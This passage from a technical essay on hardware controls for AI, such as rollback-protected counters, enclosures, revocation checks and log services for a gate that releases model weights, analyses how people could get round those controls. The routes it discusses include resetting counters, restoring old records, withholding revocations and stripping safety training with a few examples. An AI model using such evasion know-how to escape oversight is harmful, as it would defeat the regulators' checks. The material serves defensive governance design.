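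The technical details are in a companion report by Petrie and Aarne (2025), *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They want the processor to have enough ordinary permanent memory for months of logs, and they require some secure permanent memory to detect changes to the ordinary memory. The secure memory would serve the same purpose as the protected root of a Merkle tree, but they don't choose a type.

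They also describe a way to count the computing that went into a model without using a permanent counter. After each power cut, the processor starts a new session with a new identity and a count of zero. When it sends data to another processor, it attaches the counts of all the sessions that contributed to the data. The receiving processor keeps the highest count it has seen for each session, so it doesn't count the same work twice.

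A developer could restart the chips to reset their operation count to zero, then load a partly trained model as though it were new data. To prevent this, the system could accept outside data only after an auditor has inspected it, or after a delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations. The developer must then be unable to reset the evidence of when the data first existed, such as an auditor's dated copy of its hash.

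Petrie and Aarne include resetting a count of operations among the physical attacks they expect. How strong the enclosure has to be depends on who might try it:

| Purpose | Likely attacker | What the enclosure must do |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company acting secretly through a few trusted employees | Show inspectors that someone has tampered |
| Checking compliance with a treaty | A state acting secretly, perhaps with hundreds of people | Show inspectors that someone has tampered |
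| Enforcing a treaty | A state that breaks it openly, perhaps with thousands of experts | Disable the chip before the attacker gets control |

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. Cooling and repairs also make enclosures harder to use. They cite a Meta training run on 16,000 chips that stopped 466 times in 54 days, with hardware faults causing most of the unplanned stops. Technicians can't easily replace a faulty part in an enclosure that should stay closed. If the gate ran in such an enclosure, a false tamper alarm could erase its keys, so the operator would need to keep a copy of the log and a recovery key elsewhere.

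### Rules for open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it. Gomes argues that restricting such models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards unsupervised ones, and that governments should put some of the safeguards into hardware instead. His three initial rules would require large training runs to produce signed records, require governed chips to report regularly that they comply, and allow the most capable models to run only as approved instances that nobody can duplicate. He cites Keyfort and TALOS, the system for moving protected programs between machines, as part of the technical foundation for the last rule.

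*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* presents Keyfort, which adds counters, version checks and limits on copies to the security monitor, the firmware that manages protected programs on RISC-V processors. Each counter belongs to a program's identity rather than to one version, so a gate could keep its counter through an update. The monitor also blocks copies of a program beyond the number the program permits, which is one by default.

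Keyfort's monitor maintains its counters in software, so they stay reliable across restarts only if the device stores them in memory that resists rollback, such as a replay-protected memory block (RPMB). The limit on copies has the same weakness during a move to another device. If the monitor crashes and an attacker restores old records of the move, both copies may run.

The researchers tested Keyfort on small development boards, with cars and connected devices in mind. Using a counter added less than 2% to the time needed to save or load a program's state. They report no test with an RPMB. The largest program state they moved was 1 MB, and moving it interrupted the program for 3.7 seconds. That size is ample for the gate's records but far smaller than a large model such as DeepSeek V3, whose 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB at one byte each.

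Vasileiadis and colleagues claim that TALOS protects strongly against forks when used with hardware monotonic counters. The systems Gomes cites can limit the running copies of a protected program on participating machines, but they can't limit copies of a file, so they support a narrower conclusion than his rule requires. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run them on a computer without these protections.

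The rule could work for encrypted weights that only approved devices can decrypt, but such a model would no longer be open-weight by Gomes's own definition. He acknowledges that older chips will remain outside any such scheme for years, and that most confidential computing still runs on general-purpose processors instead of AI chips.

### Choosing a store for each record

The gate's five records change at different rates, and different people would benefit from resetting them.

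| Record | How often it changes | What a reset restores | Suitable store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases used | Ten times in all | Spent releases | A counter in the service that holds the decryption key |
| Revoked approvals | Perhaps a few times a day | Withdrawn approvals | An outside service that the gate asks before each release |
| Compute allowance | Continuously while chips run | Spent computing time | A counter in the chip or its enclosure, charged in blocks |
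| Log head | With every entry, including refusals | A shorter log that someone can continue differently | A log service under different management |
| Evaluation results | With each new test or model version | A pass that a later test overturned | Signed files, with withdrawn passes in the revocation list |

The count of releases used changes so rarely that the store's speed and wear hardly matter, so the operator can choose a store based on the likely attacker. A discrete TPM can protect the count from an administrator if the gate runs in a TEE and reads the counter in an authenticated session. But the weights of a leading AI model may attract attackers who can open the server, and attacks such as TEE.fail show that a TEE may not stop them.

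A separate service should then hold the key that decrypts the weights and keep its own count. For the tenth release, it raises the count to 10, encrypts the key for the recipient named in the approval and sends it. The gate never has the key, so an attacker who takes over the gate can't keep it for an eleventh release. The service needs rollback protection too, which a group of machines run by different organisations could provide.

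**Revoked approvals.** A counter can show that the gate's revocation list hasn't been rolled back, but not that the latest revocation has arrived. An attacker who controls the network could withhold a revocation without restoring an older list, and the gate would keep using an outdated list that matched its counter.

Petrie's alternative for chips without protected memory also solves this problem. Before each release, the gate sends a new random number to the revocation service, which signs it together with the latest list's hash. The gate blocks the release if its own list has a different hash or if no answer arrives. If the gate has to work offline, an RPMB can hold a short list, but staff can't be sure a revocation has taken effect until the gate confirms it. Approvals that expire after a day would limit the damage if the gate has a reliable clock.

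**Compute allowance.** A chip performs operations far too quickly to update a permanent counter after each one. It can deduct from its allowance in blocks instead, as Petrie's licences do. If the total allowance is *A* and each block is *b*, the counter goes up about *A*/*b* times. Each crash wastes at most one block, so *r* crashes waste at most *rb*. Replacing the lost allowance takes up to *r* more increments.

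Suppose a developer may use 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. With blocks of 1,000 chip-hours, the counter goes up once an hour, 720 times in all. Ten crashes would waste at most 10,000 chip-hours, or 1.4% of the allowance. A TPM could handle this many increments, but a chip with a few hundred spare fuses could not. With blocks of 10,000 chip-hours, 72 increments would be enough, but ten crashes could waste up to 14%.

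Each block must name the chips that may use it, or the developer could reuse the same permission on another thousand chips. The developer probably owns the chips and could cut the wire that carries reports of their work, which would make even a perfectly protected counter useless. The meter therefore needs as much protection as the counter.

The log changes more often than any other record the gate writes, and an outsider can make it change by sending bad requests. Logs of AI computing can also be large. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that describing every computation would take 10 KB a second per chip, which comes to about 78 GB in 90 days. A small protected memory could hold only the log's latest hash, called the **log head**. Saving that hash once a minute would take 129,600 writes in 90 days, more than the 100,000 that Parno and colleagues expected a TPM's permanent memory to survive.

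The gate should therefore send the log head to an outside log service and wait for its signature before each release. Routine entries and refusals can share an update, but each release needs its own. The service should not belong to the team that wants the releases, since that team gains most from a shorter log.

**Evaluation results.** A safety test applies to one model, so the result must include a hash of its weights. Otherwise, someone could pass the test with one model and release another. Any change to the weights changes the hash, and the gate should then require a new test, because even a small change can make a model less safe. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The result should also identify the test version and any active safeguards, since the same weights may behave differently without those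 safeguards.

An old pass still describes the old model after the developer releases a newer one, but it becomes misleading if a later test finds a danger in the same weights. Suppose a model passes in March and fails a better test in June. An attacker who restores the April records brings back a genuine pass for those weights. The evaluators should withdraw the March result through the revocation list, and the gate should check that list just before release. The evaluators also need their own signing key that the developer can't use.

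The use count, revocation list and log head already share one signed record. The operator can add the hashes of the evaluation results to that record, so that the same counter protects all four. The compute allowance needs a separate counter because it changes on other machines.

### What no counter covers

Once a recipient has the unencrypted weights, a counter can't recall them, and revoking approval only prevents another release to that recipient. The hardware that Petrie and colleagues propose could preserve more control by encrypting the weights so that only particular devices can decrypt them. If those devices also needed regular licence renewals, a regulator could later stop them from running the model. This control would fail if anyone extracted the weights from even one enclosure.

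Rollback protection also preserves wrong decisions. If an evaluator overlooks a dangerous ability, the gate protects the mistaken pass from tampering and acts on it. If someone steals a regulator's signing key, they can issue new licences with increasing numbers, and the chips will accept them. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, which makes theft harder but doesn't correct a mistake they all share. The gate therefore needs a way to add corrections as new entries, and people authorised to add them quickly.

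Finally, someone may take the weights without going through the gate. An engineer might copy them from the training team's storage, or a thief might find an old backup. The gate's count would remain at 3, its log would verify and its counter would match. Petrie and Aarne point out a similar gap in records from TEEs, which can prove what software ran on a machine but can't stop a developer from running other software elsewhere. To find such copies, investigators need evidence from outside the gate, such as inspections of the machines that could run the weights and access logs from every place that stores them.
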